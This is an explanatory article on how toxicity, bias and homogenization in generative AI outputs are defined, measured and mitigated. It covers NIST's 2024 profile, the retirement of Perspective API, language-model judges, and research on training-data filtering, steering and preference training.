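# Toxicity, bias and homogenization in generative AI outputs: how they are managed and where the measures fall short

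## What are toxicity, bias and homogenization, and why are they managed together?

Generative AI systems, such as chat assistants and image generators, produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Toxicity, demographic bias and homogenization are three problems with their output that often appear together in policy documents.

Toxicity means hateful, demeaning, threatening or abusive content. If a customer-service chatbot answers a complaint with an ethnic slur, anyone who reads the answer can see that it is toxic. Milder cases are harder to classify because people disagree about where rudeness ends and abuse begins, and each measuring tool uses its own definition.

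Demographic bias is a systematic difference in how a model portrays or treats people based on characteristics such as race, gender or disability. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a judge fifty times and gets forty-eight men. No single picture is wrong, since many judges are men. Detecting the bias requires counting the men across all the pictures and comparing the total with some standard for what it should be.

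Homogenization is a loss of variety across outputs, so that different users or different models produce similar content. If forty applicants for one job each ask an assistant for a cover letter, the recruiter may read forty letters with the same opening and structure. Each letter is competent on its own, so only the recruiter, who reads them all, can see the problem.

These differences affect how the problems can be managed. Software that inspects one output at a time can catch the slur, but it cannot detect that forty-eight of fifty judges were men or that the letters all sound alike.

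### Portrayal and opportunity

Researchers distinguish between representational and allocative harms from bias. A representational harm is a skewed portrayal of a group, such as judges who are nearly always men or stories in which the immigrant is always the thief. An allocative harm is an unfair distribution of opportunities or resources. If an employer uses a model to rank job applications, and the model ranks some applicants lower because of the ethnicity their names suggest, those people lose interviews even though nobody reads a demeaning word. The same association inside a model can cause both harms, but the evidence for them differs. Researchers can establish representational harm from a collection of outputs, but they need to examine decisions and their consequences to establish allocative harm.

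Some cases fit neither description well. A model may work worse for certain users, such as those who write in a dialect or a small language. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers this case in the final text of the generative AI profile for its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (July 2024). It warns that people may wrongly trust a system to work equally well for everyone, which could leave the group it serves badly worse off than with no AI at all.

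Harm can only be judged against a baseline, as NIST points out in a footnote, and people can reasonably disagree about which baseline is right when the complaint is a disparity between groups. For example, a translation tool might be good in Spanish and mediocre in Quechua. Quechua speakers get less from it than Spanish speakers but may still get more than before, unless a clinic has dismissed its interpreter because it has the tool. NIST chose examples in which someone is worse off than they would have been without any AI system, because those are unambiguous. This leaves open the many cases in which everyone gains but some gain much less.

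### How an assistant is built, and where each harm can enter

Developers start building a text assistant with training data, a very large collection of web pages, books, code and other writing. They discard some of it before training, including duplicates and pages marked as harmful by a filter, which is a separate classifier that scores content and blocks whatever exceeds a threshold. All three harms can enter at this point because the collection contains abuse, covers some groups and languages far better than others, and repeats common phrasings and opinions much more often than rare ones.

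The developer then trains a base model only to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training software adjusts the model to make the word that actually came next more probable. A base model therefore continues whatever text it receives. Given an abusive comment thread, it is likely to produce more abuse.

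A made-up example shows how bias and sameness can arise in a single step. Suppose that in the training data "the nurse said that" is followed by "she" nine times in ten and by "he" once. A well-trained model will give the two words probabilities near 0.9 and 0.1. If the finished product picks words at random in those proportions, its output reproduces the skew of the data. If it always picks the most likely word, it writes "she" 100 per cent of the time instead of 90, which both strengthens the stereotype and removes the variety.

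Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on example answers and then on preferences or rewards. People or other models compare answers, and training makes the better-rated kind more likely. Much of an assistant's politeness and many of its refusals come from this stage, so it is one of the main defences against toxicity. It can also introduce problems the base model did not have. The model picks up the raters' blind spots, and a mild preference for one style of answer, repeated over many thousands of judgements, can make other styles rare.

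The remaining steps happen while the assistant is in use. A system prompt, which the developer or operator places before the user's messages, gives standing instructions such as "you are a recruiting assistant for this firm". One careless line, such as a request to favour candidates who "fit our culture", can introduce bias into a model that had tested well. An input filter may check the user's request, and an output filter may check the answer. Filters can let toxic content through, and they can also block harmless content (a false positive), which denies someone a legitimate answer. If the false positives fall mainly on one group, the filter itself becomes a source of bias.

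Different companies often handle these stages. One firm trains the model, and hundreds of others write system prompts and build products on it. A hospital or bank that buys such a product usually cannot inspect the training data or change the post-training, so it relies on the vendor's disclosures and its own tests.

### One risk in April 2024, two in July

NIST published a general AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 then directed the agency to write a companion for generative AI. NIST released the public draft of that companion, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), on 29 April as NIST AI 600-1. The draft lists twelve risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons and copyright infringement, and the eleventh is "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization".

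NIST's short definition of this risk covers three problems: public exposure to toxic, hateful or stereotyping content is hard to control, models perform worse for some sub-groups and for languages other than English, and data and outputs become undesirably uniform, which lowers their quality. The longer description defines toxicity very broadly, as "negative, disrespectful, or unreasonable content or language", which, read literally, would include a harsh restaurant review.

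In the draft, NIST gave two reasons for grouping toxicity, bias and homogenization. The first is that toxicity and bias "can also lead to homogenization", by which it meant similar aesthetic styles, less diverse content, and the promotion of selected opinions or values at scale. The second is that many products rely on a few foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained on broad data. The biases of such a model could create what NIST called "bottlenecks", single points of failure from which one instance of discrimination or exclusion spreads to many downstream applications.

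The bottleneck argument is the stronger of the two. If a hundred recruiting tools call the same model and the model marks down a certain kind of applicant, that applicant risks the same rejection a hundred times, unless the individual tools correct for it. If the tools used unrelated models with unrelated faults, one rejection would be a poor predictor of the next. This reliance by many organisations on the same or similar models is called algorithmic monoculture. The causal claim is plausible for bias, as the example of the nurses suggests, but much less so for toxicity. The draft does not explain how hateful output would make outputs more alike, and toxic outputs could vary widely.

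NIST's final profile, released on 26 July 2024, groups the risks differently. It moved hateful content into a risk named "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", alongside incitement, threats and advice on self-harm. It kept bias and homogenization together, as "Harmful Bias or Homogenization" in the list of risks and "Harmful Bias and Homogenization" in the section heading and action tables. NIST also dropped the word "toxicity" from the risk names and changed its causal claim, describing bias as "mutually reinforcing" with homogenization but making no such claim about hateful content. By the reasoning above, this is an improvement.

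The two new risks overlap. The July list groups stereotyping content with hateful content, but NIST notes that the spread of stereotyping content worsens representational harms and refers the reader to the section on bias. A demeaning caricature of an ethnic group belongs to both categories. The levels of risk overlap too. In one footnote NIST suggests classing bias and homogenization as technical risks of a model, but elsewhere in the same text it gives monoculture as an example of an "ecosystem" risk, which lies beyond any single system or organisation. A company can test its own model for bias, but it can hardly find out alone whether its competitors' models make the same mistakes.

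### What NIST suggested doing

Most of the draft is tables of actions, sorted under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and labelled by risk. The actions labelled "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" are a fair list of the measures organisations try.

The advice on filtering is simply to block harmful or biased output, using either fixed rules or additional models that flag suspect requests and answers. The advice on bias is much more detailed. NIST suggests running benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and recording how they differ from the setting in which people will use the system. It recommends counterfactual tests, which change only a demographic cue, such as a name, and compare the answers. It also recommends prompts with almost no context, such as "leader" or "bad guys", to show what sort of person the model supplies when the user hasn't specified one.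 For a system already in use, an organisation can sample real traffic and have people label the demeaning outputs. When a model informs a decision with a definite outcome, such as whether to grant a loan, NIST also recommends statistical measures of fairness between groups.

Other actions apply beyond the model itself. Buyers should check that a vendor's documentation is meaningfully transparent and watch its release schedule for irregularities. They should have policies on data redundancy, including copies of the model, and check whether complaint and recourse channels work equally well for different sub-groups. Many of the labelled actions concern staff, such as recruiting testers and incident-response teams from varied backgrounds.

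Homogenization gets the least attention, although it is part of the name. A few actions address it directly: removing duplicates from training data, ranking monoculture among an organisation's risks, and checking that training data is not uniform AI-generated material, which can lead to model collapse (the loss of rare cases when models are trained on other models' output). None of the labelled actions tests how similar a system's outputs are. The tables also include no evidence on how well any of the measures works, so they are best read as a list of candidates.

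The final version is still long, with more than 200 actions across the twelve risks, according to *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* in Tech Policy Press. It includes vendor checks and resources for recourse, both now under the label for bias and homogenization.

### The profile's status since 2024

NIST intends the framework and the profile for voluntary use. An organisation may adopt all of it, some of it or none.

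President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but NIST did not withdraw the profile that the order had called for. In mid-2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the July 2024 text and no replacement. The only new item was a concept note, dated 7 April 2026, for another profile on critical infrastructure such as power and water.

NIST is, however, revising the parent framework. The web edition of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) records that the White House told NIST, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction concerns the 2023 framework and does not mention the generative AI profile. But the profile has sections on information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias, so it would be odd for NIST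 to change the framework and leave the profile as it is.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", so anyone looking for these documents will now find both terms. According to the lawyer Jennifer Dickey, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (*AI by any other name?*). NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has had the new heading since its latest update on 30 September 2026, but the framework keeps its old name there.

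### Why the measures can conflict

Reducing one harm may worsen another, although grouping several under a single heading can suggest that progress on one is progress on all. NIST allowed for such trade-offs in its draft, which tells organisations to assess their output filters for bias and to review possible sources of bias, including the removal of hate speech from training data.

Filters detect words and patterns that often accompany abuse, which can include the names of frequently abused groups. A gay teenager who tells an assistant what his classmates call him may use the same words they do. A filter that cannot distinguish the report from the insult will block both, and a stricter threshold will block more of each. The effect can be worse when training data is filtered, because false positives remove a group's own writing. The base model then learns about that group mainly from what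 other people have written about it, so its treatment of the group gets worse even as its toxicity score improves.

Post-training can narrow answers in a similar way, even when every rater is sensible. Suppose a question has two good answers, and 55 out of 100 raters prefer the first. A model rewarded only for approval scores highest by giving the first answer every time, so the answer the other 45 preferred disappears. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If those 45 raters come mostly from one country or age group, the loss of variety is also a demographic bias, and an output filter wouldn't catch it because the remaining answer is a good one.

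## How is toxicity in AI outputs measured?

No developer can read everything a model writes, so researchers measure toxicity on samples. They give the model a fixed set of prompts and run each answer through a second program that scores its toxicity. The result depends on the prompts and the number of answers per prompt, but most of all on the scorer. For nearly a decade the standard scorer was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which will shut it down at the end of December 2026.

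### The standard test

The test that most others copy comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, drawing equally from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut every sentence in half. The first half became the prompt. The test then has four steps:

1. The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, every one up to 20 tokens long.
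2. The scorer gives each continuation a number from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic.
3. For each prompt, the researchers keep only the highest of the 25 scores. The average of these maximums over all prompts is the *expected maximum toxicity*.
4. They count the prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. The share of such prompts is the *toxicity probability*.

Both figures describe the worst of 25 attempts, which makes them easy to misread. If each continuation has a 2% chance of being toxic, the chance that all 25 are harmless is 0.98^25, or about 0.60, so about 40% of prompts yield at least one toxic continuation. Reading that 40% as the chance that a single answer is toxic would overstate the risk twentyfold. In 2020 GPT-3 had a toxicity probability of 0.50 on harmless prompts. If every prompt carried the same risk, a rate of only about 2.7% per continuation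 would produce that figure.

But real prompts differ in risk. If 2% of prompts always led to toxic text and the rest never did, the overall rate would still be 2%, but the toxicity probability would be 2% instead of 40%. The toxicity probability also depends on how many continuations researchers sample per prompt. With five, the model in the first example would score about 10%. A toxicity probability means little unless the researchers also report how many continuations they sampled and what share of them was toxic.

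The metrics are still in use, but not always with the same meaning. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) applied them to seven open models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On harmless prompts, Llama's base version had a toxicity probability of 20% and its post-trained version under 3%. On toxic prompts, the figures were 99% and 63%. The drop after post-training is believable, but the paper describes toxicity probability as an average score, which can't be right because the base model's average on toxic prompts, 0.99, would be higher than its maximum, 0.84. So it would be unwise to compare these figures with older ones.

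### Perspective API and its closure

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, and news publishers used it to moderate reader comments. A program sends Perspective a short text and gets back a toxicity score, with separate scores for attributes such as insults, threats and attacks on identity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. The service was fast and free, and eventually covered 18 languages.

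Perspective was trained on comments written by people, and it was less reliable on machine-generated text. When Gehman and colleagues checked 100 human-written documents by hand, their judgements matched Perspective's ratings 88% of the time. For 100 continuations by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, agreement fell to 80%.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no help with migration. Jigsaw's stated reason is that AI has advanced and fewer people need a standalone tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers and shows how many researchers had come to depend on Perspective. Of these papers, 83 tested Perspective against other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure hostility in online discussion and 29 used it to filter training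 data. The remaining 18 were critiques.

After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to check an old score or produce a new one on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare a new scorer with Perspective on those texts, but they can't use the archive to score a new model's outputs.

Their position paper takes most of its evidence from earlier studies. They concede that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors may be as bad or worse.

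### What a score of 0.9 means

Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. This is a serious gap for chat assistants, because if a user makes a racist claim and the assistant answers "Yes, I completely agree", the answer alone contains nothing to flag. Perspective can just as easily flag harmless text, such as affectionate insults between friends.

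Jigsaw's definition of toxicity is also inconsistent. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its public wording requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, while its instructions to the people who labelled the training data accepted either. The second criterion is doubtful because abuse does not reliably drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

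Gehman and colleagues treated Jigsaw's toxicity score as a probability, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real body of text. The two positions are compatible, because a score can be accurate on that collection and still overstate the chance of toxicity where toxic text is rarer. Suppose that nine in ten texts scoring 0.9 in the balanced collection are toxic, and that an assistant's answers are toxic 2% of the time, which means 49 harmless answers for each toxic one. If the scorer makes mistakes at the same rates as before, only 9 in 58 answers scoring 0.9 are toxic, or about 16%. Among answers scoring 0.5, the share is 2%.

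The number of outputs that score above 0.5 isn't an estimate of how many are toxic. Comparing two models on the same prompts is safer, if the scorer treats their styles alike and doesn't change between the two tests.

### When the scorer changes

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time because slurs and coded language evolve, but it gave researchers no version numbers and didn't announce every update.

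Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, ran the unchanged 2020 prompts through Perspective again in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, and 232 that had not counted as toxic now did. The paper reports a 49% net fall in the number of toxic prompts, a figure that Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but the counts in the paper's table (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%.

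They then rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark of language models that had been running for only about six months. The share of outputs counted as toxic changed for only 13 models, but this caused 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic.

Newer versions of Perspective generally gave lower toxicity scores, so these changes don't average out. A developer who compared a new model with an older published result would have seen an improvement that came partly from the change in Perspective. Rescoring the old outputs alongside the new ones avoids this problem, but it will be impossible from January 2027.

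### Hate without slurs, and slurs without hate

Even a perfectly stable scorer could measure the wrong thing. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) reports that people saw clear differences in civility between three US news programmes, but Perspective's scores could not reliably distinguish them. A 2025 test by Gervais and colleagues, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, compared Perspective with human coding of political incivility in tweets from the US Congress. Perspective's best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33.

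F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are uncivil) and recall (the share of uncivil texts that the tool flags). It equals twice their product divided by their sum, so a perfect score is 1 and a low value of either makes F1 low. For comparison, flagging every tweet would earn an F1 of 0.33 if one in five were uncivil. But Jigsaw built Perspective to detect toxicity, not political incivility, so this result reflects worse on the researchers who used it to detect incivility than on the tool.

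Detecting hate speech is closer to Perspective's purpose, but it still missed hateful text and flagged harmless text. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) ran more than five million queries through five commercial moderation services in 2024, including Perspective. One dataset, ToxiGen, consists largely of implicit hate, such as a sentence that ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements in it and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. On HateXplain, which contains short, explicit posts, it missed 21% of the hateful posts and flagged 42% of the rest.

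Part of the problem was the threshold for counting a statement as toxic. When Perspective scored one hateful and one harmless statement from ToxiGen, it gave the hateful one the higher score about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful statements but also produced more false positives.

The rest came from the services' reliance on particular words. When the auditors changed only the group named in a sentence, from a majority to a minority, the services' hate scores rose in most cases, and most of all for LGBTQIA+ terms, especially "gay". The services also flagged reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, and counterspeech, in which someone repeats an insult to condemn it. A researcher who relies on such a scorer can rate a model that discusses gay history as more toxic than one that avoids the subject, and can rate polite racism as harmless.

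The datasets also contain labeling errors. When two of the auditors reread a sample of Perspective's apparent mistakes, they judged about 13% of its "false positives" to be hateful and about 11% of its "misses" to be harmless.

### Using one tool to filter and to grade

Such errors are hardest to notice when a developer uses the same tool to remove toxic pages from the training data and to grade the finished model.

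A filter with these faults removes harmless pages by gay writers and keeps polite racism, so the model learns to write less text like those pages and more polite racism. A grader with the same faults counts both changes as improvements or fails to detect them. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this happened across the field, because Perspective was used to label training data, filter data and then grade the resulting systems.

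*RealToxicityPrompts* contains an early case of Perspective being used both to select training text and to measure the result. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on web text with low toxicity scores, and its toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23. Much of that fall is probably real, since Perspective detects crude abuse best, but measuring how much requires a grader with different faults. The same is true when a language model both supplies the rewards in post-training and judges the result.

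### Open classifiers

Some replacements are classifiers that anyone can download and keep, so at least they can't change without the user's knowledge. The most used is Detoxify, which covers seven languages. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. They warn in its documentation that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent.

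Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma take a written policy as input along with the text, so researchers can state what they mean by toxicity. But two teams with different policies then measure different things under the same name. OpenAI's free moderation service has risks closer to Perspective's, because OpenAI fixes the categories and can change the model behind the "latest" label. Hartmann and colleagues found no classifier with both a clear definition of what it measures and fixed, citable versions.

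### Language models as judges

The other common replacement for Perspective is a general language model instructed to judge toxicity. The researcher gives it a definition of toxicity, a rating scale and the text, and can include the surrounding conversation, which Perspective would not have used.

The political science paper *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate politicians' tweets from 0 to 3. The prompt specifies that criticism of policy, without insults or contempt, counts as civil. The paper prints the prompt word for word and names the dated version of the model. These steps address the problems of vague definitions and silent retraining, but OpenAI could still withdraw the model, as Jigsaw is withdrawing Perspective.

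It is hard to establish whether judges agree with people because most texts are harmless, so raters can agree often by chance. Two raters who each label a random 95% of texts safe will agree about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

By this measure, recent judges do well on clear questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour by AI systems, the judge agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.71, and the raters agreed with each other at 0.76. For classifying answers as safe or unsafe, *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges decided whether a model had complied with a request for misinformation. They matched people more than 85% of the time in most languages, but did notably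 worse in Igbo.

None of these three tests is specifically about toxicity. In *IndicSafeEval*, the human annotators used the same scoring guidelines as the judge, so high agreement means that the judge applies the guidelines much as people would, but not necessarily that the guidelines match what readers find abusive.

There is less evidence on toxicity itself. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compares automatic scores with human ratings of rewritten toxic text in nine languages. A purpose-built toxicity classifier beat all the language-model judges only in Chinese, and in the other languages its scores correlated poorly with the human ratings. These results favour judges over classifiers but don't show that the judges are good enough.

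Judges are also inconsistent. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the same answers in English and in five translations. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. On prompts about subjects such as violence and crime, the judges' safety verdicts had alphas between 0.37 and 0.80 across languages. On prompts about matters such as financial advice, one judge gave matching verdicts 99% of the time but had an alpha of only 0.09, because it called nearly everything safe. Another judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, called most of that advice unsafe when the others did not. The study had no human labels to show which judge was right. Its models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

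### Measuring toxicity in other languages

Perspective's limits affected which languages researchers studied. RTP-LX, which is derived from *RealToxicityPrompts*, covers 28 languages, but *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) tests only the 17 that Perspective could score. Perspective's scores were also inconsistent across the languages it supported. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case from 2021 in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

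Translating an English toxicity test into other languages doesn't make its scores comparable across them. *Aya Model* (2024) found that when harmless English prompts were translated, more of them scored as toxic in some languages than in others. The scorer may not have been the only cause, since half of an English sentence can differ in content from half of its Korean translation.

For RTP-LX, people adapted the prompts to each language and native speakers labelled the harms. This is slower, but it can capture insults with no English equivalent. Language models haven't removed the need for this human work. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) conclude in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that the models generalise well as toxicity detectors but are often poorly calibrated and inconsistent with local norms.

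### Human panels

All of these tools need people to check them. Human labelling is expensive, and reading abuse for a living can do lasting psychological harm, so researchers have to choose carefully what people read. *HateDay* (2024) used a random sample of 240,000 tweets from a single day, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Hate is as rare in a random sample as it is in real life, unlike in a test set that is half toxic. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective detected hate speech poorly on this data, but better than academic models did. For a chat assistant, the equivalent is to sample real traffic and have people label it, as NIST suggests.

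Human raters also disagree with one another. The two auditors who classified errors for *Lost in Moderation* shared a codebook and discussed hard cases, but their agreement (kappa) was still only about 0.6. The usual practice is to take a majority vote, which gives an answer that six out of ten raters call toxic the same label as one that all ten call toxic. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues recommend scores that reflect how many raters agree, with disagreements broken down by who the raters are and which group the text targets. A majority vote could hide, for example, that the four raters who saw no harm in an answer were the only ones on the panel who belonged to the group it describes.

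## How do developers keep toxic output from reaching users, and at what cost?

Developers can reduce toxicity by changing the training data, the model's post-training, the way it generates each answer, or the system prompt, and by screening requests and responses in the finished product. Each of these measures may also make answers less fluent, slow them down or block harmless ones.

Most published experiments use small open models, because outsiders can't retrain a commercial assistant or change its internal workings. Several still use GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. These experiments are good evidence of how a method works and what kind of side effects it has, but the effects may be larger or smaller in a current assistant.

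### Filtering and rewriting the training data

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used two classifiers to find harmful training data. Each rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and the higher rating was kept. This catches more harmful pages than either classifier alone, but a harmless page can be flagged if either one misjudges it.

Even a small amount of unsafe text in the training data can make a model give unsafe answers more often. *DATE-LM* (2025) compares models trained only on harmless examples with models trained on a mix that included a small proportion of unsafe ones. On prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 32.0% of the time after the harmless training and 40.7% after the mixed training, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

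Removing toxic text from training data can also reduce bias. In the small corpus used for *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them all made the trained model significantly less biased and slightly less capable. Removing the same number of harmless sentences reduced capability as much but bias less. The model therefore became less capable because it had less text to train on, and less biased largely because the toxic sentences were gone.

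But deleting a page from the training data also removes its facts. A filter may discard a museum's page about lynching along with posts that celebrate it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and lost less of the knowledge they wanted to keep. They were trying to remove medical knowledge, though, and medical terms are easier to pick out than the words that make a sentence demeaning.

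Developers can also rewrite the text. Maini and colleagues had a language model turn the caption of a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, with the aim of keeping any useful knowledge in them.

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote a hate-speech dataset in this way and trained existing models further on the result. For GPT2-XL, the toxicity probability (the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25) fell from 0.54 to 0.18. It also fell from 0.40 to 0.19 on prompts about disability, a subject they had left out of the rewritten data.

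Training on the rewritten texts made the models' output less fluent and less varied. Researchers often measure fluency by perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a reference model to predict. A perplexity of 10 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from ten equally likely options. GPT2-XL's perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5, and the variety of its two-word phrases fell by about half. The perplexity of Llama 2 7B, a newer model, rose more, from 7.5 to 18.4. The drop in toxicity may be overstated, because Shao and colleagues used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose among the rewritten texts and to grade the models trained on them.

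In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, rewriting the corpus slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model's own style and biases entered the text.

### The dispute over removing toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that removing toxic text from the training data can make a model harder to detoxify later. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They trained other copies on C4 plus 4chan posts, raising the share of posts to 25% of the data in steps of five percentage points. Every copy got the same amount of C4, and the team trained each mixture twice.

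They tried several detoxification methods on the finished models, using 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, the dataset of mostly implicit hate, and 3,000 from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Perspective scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. They also recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column below.

| Method | Clean data: ToxiGen | Clean data: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
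|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

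Without any intervention, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it, but after each intervention in the table it was less toxic. Steering, which shifts the model's internal activations while it generates text, had the largest effect.

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength is a little unfair to the clean one, because steering did more damage to the 4chan model's language. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model with medium steering (loss 2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). The 4chan model is still much better on ToxiGen, where it scores 8.2 against 19.8 (lower is better), but slightly worse on *RealToxicityPrompts*, at 14.3 against 13.3. Preference training supports the theory more clearly, since the losses are almost equal and the 4chan model does much better on both tests. Fine-tuning on example answers, which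 isn't in the table, made little difference, with ToxiGen scores of 37.6 with 4chan data and 39.3 without.

Li and colleagues explain the result by how models represent concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction among a model's internal activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and suppressing one concept disturbs others. They define a concept's "entanglement" as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same line). In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature's entanglement fell as they added examples of it. They infer that when a model is trained on little abusive text, its representation of toxicity overlaps more with those of harmless concepts. The evidence from OLMo itself is weaker. Simple classifiers applied to its activations recognised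 toxic text only about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when 25% of the training data came from 4chan.

Steered toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan data and rose again beyond that. The model had one billion parameters and a fairly small training set, and the best share could be quite different for a large model. Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment.

Maini and colleagues reached a related conclusion with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, though they measured compliance with harmful requests instead of toxicity. The model complied with 38.8% of the requests when trained on unfiltered web text and 43.8% when trained only on the safest pages. Adding rewritten versions of moderately harmful pages lowered compliance to 33.6%, adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding lessons on why the content was harmful lowered it to 20.0%. The final step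 marked unsafe passages with a special tag during training and steered the model away from text likely to produce the tag, which lowered compliance to 8.4%.

Filtering seems to work better against dangerous knowledge than against toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats produced models that lacked the knowledge and resisted later attempts to restore it. The paper also raises the question of why filtering protects less durably against toxicity. A plausible reason is that a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words but can't work out a laboratory procedure it has never read. A model also needs some exposure to abuse to recognise it.

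Deleting toxic text is therefore easiest to justify when people will use the base model without further training. A developer who plans extensive post-training has reason to keep some toxic text, preferably rewritten or labelled, and to test the finished assistant before deciding how much to keep.

### Post-training on examples and preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method of training a model on preferences. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one judged better than the other. For each pair, the training software measures how much each answer's probability has changed from the original model, then adjusts the model to increase the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's.

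Writing these pairs is slow and unpleasant work for people. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, had each model produce its own:

1. The model generates text, then lists expressions in it that signal toxicity.
2. While it generates more text, software checks each new word against the list.
3. If a word matches, the model judges whether the whole sentence is toxic.
4. If it is, the model rewrites the sentence, and the two versions become a training pair for DPO.

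On ToxiGen prompts, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's responses that Perspective scored as toxic fell from 39.5% to 20.0%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, barely changed, from 47.5% to 47.6%. Perplexity rose from 1.85 to 4.44, but the text may not have become much worse, because repetitive text can also have a perplexity as low as 1.85. The toxic share fell more for a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, from 33.7% to 8.0%, with slightly lower perplexity.

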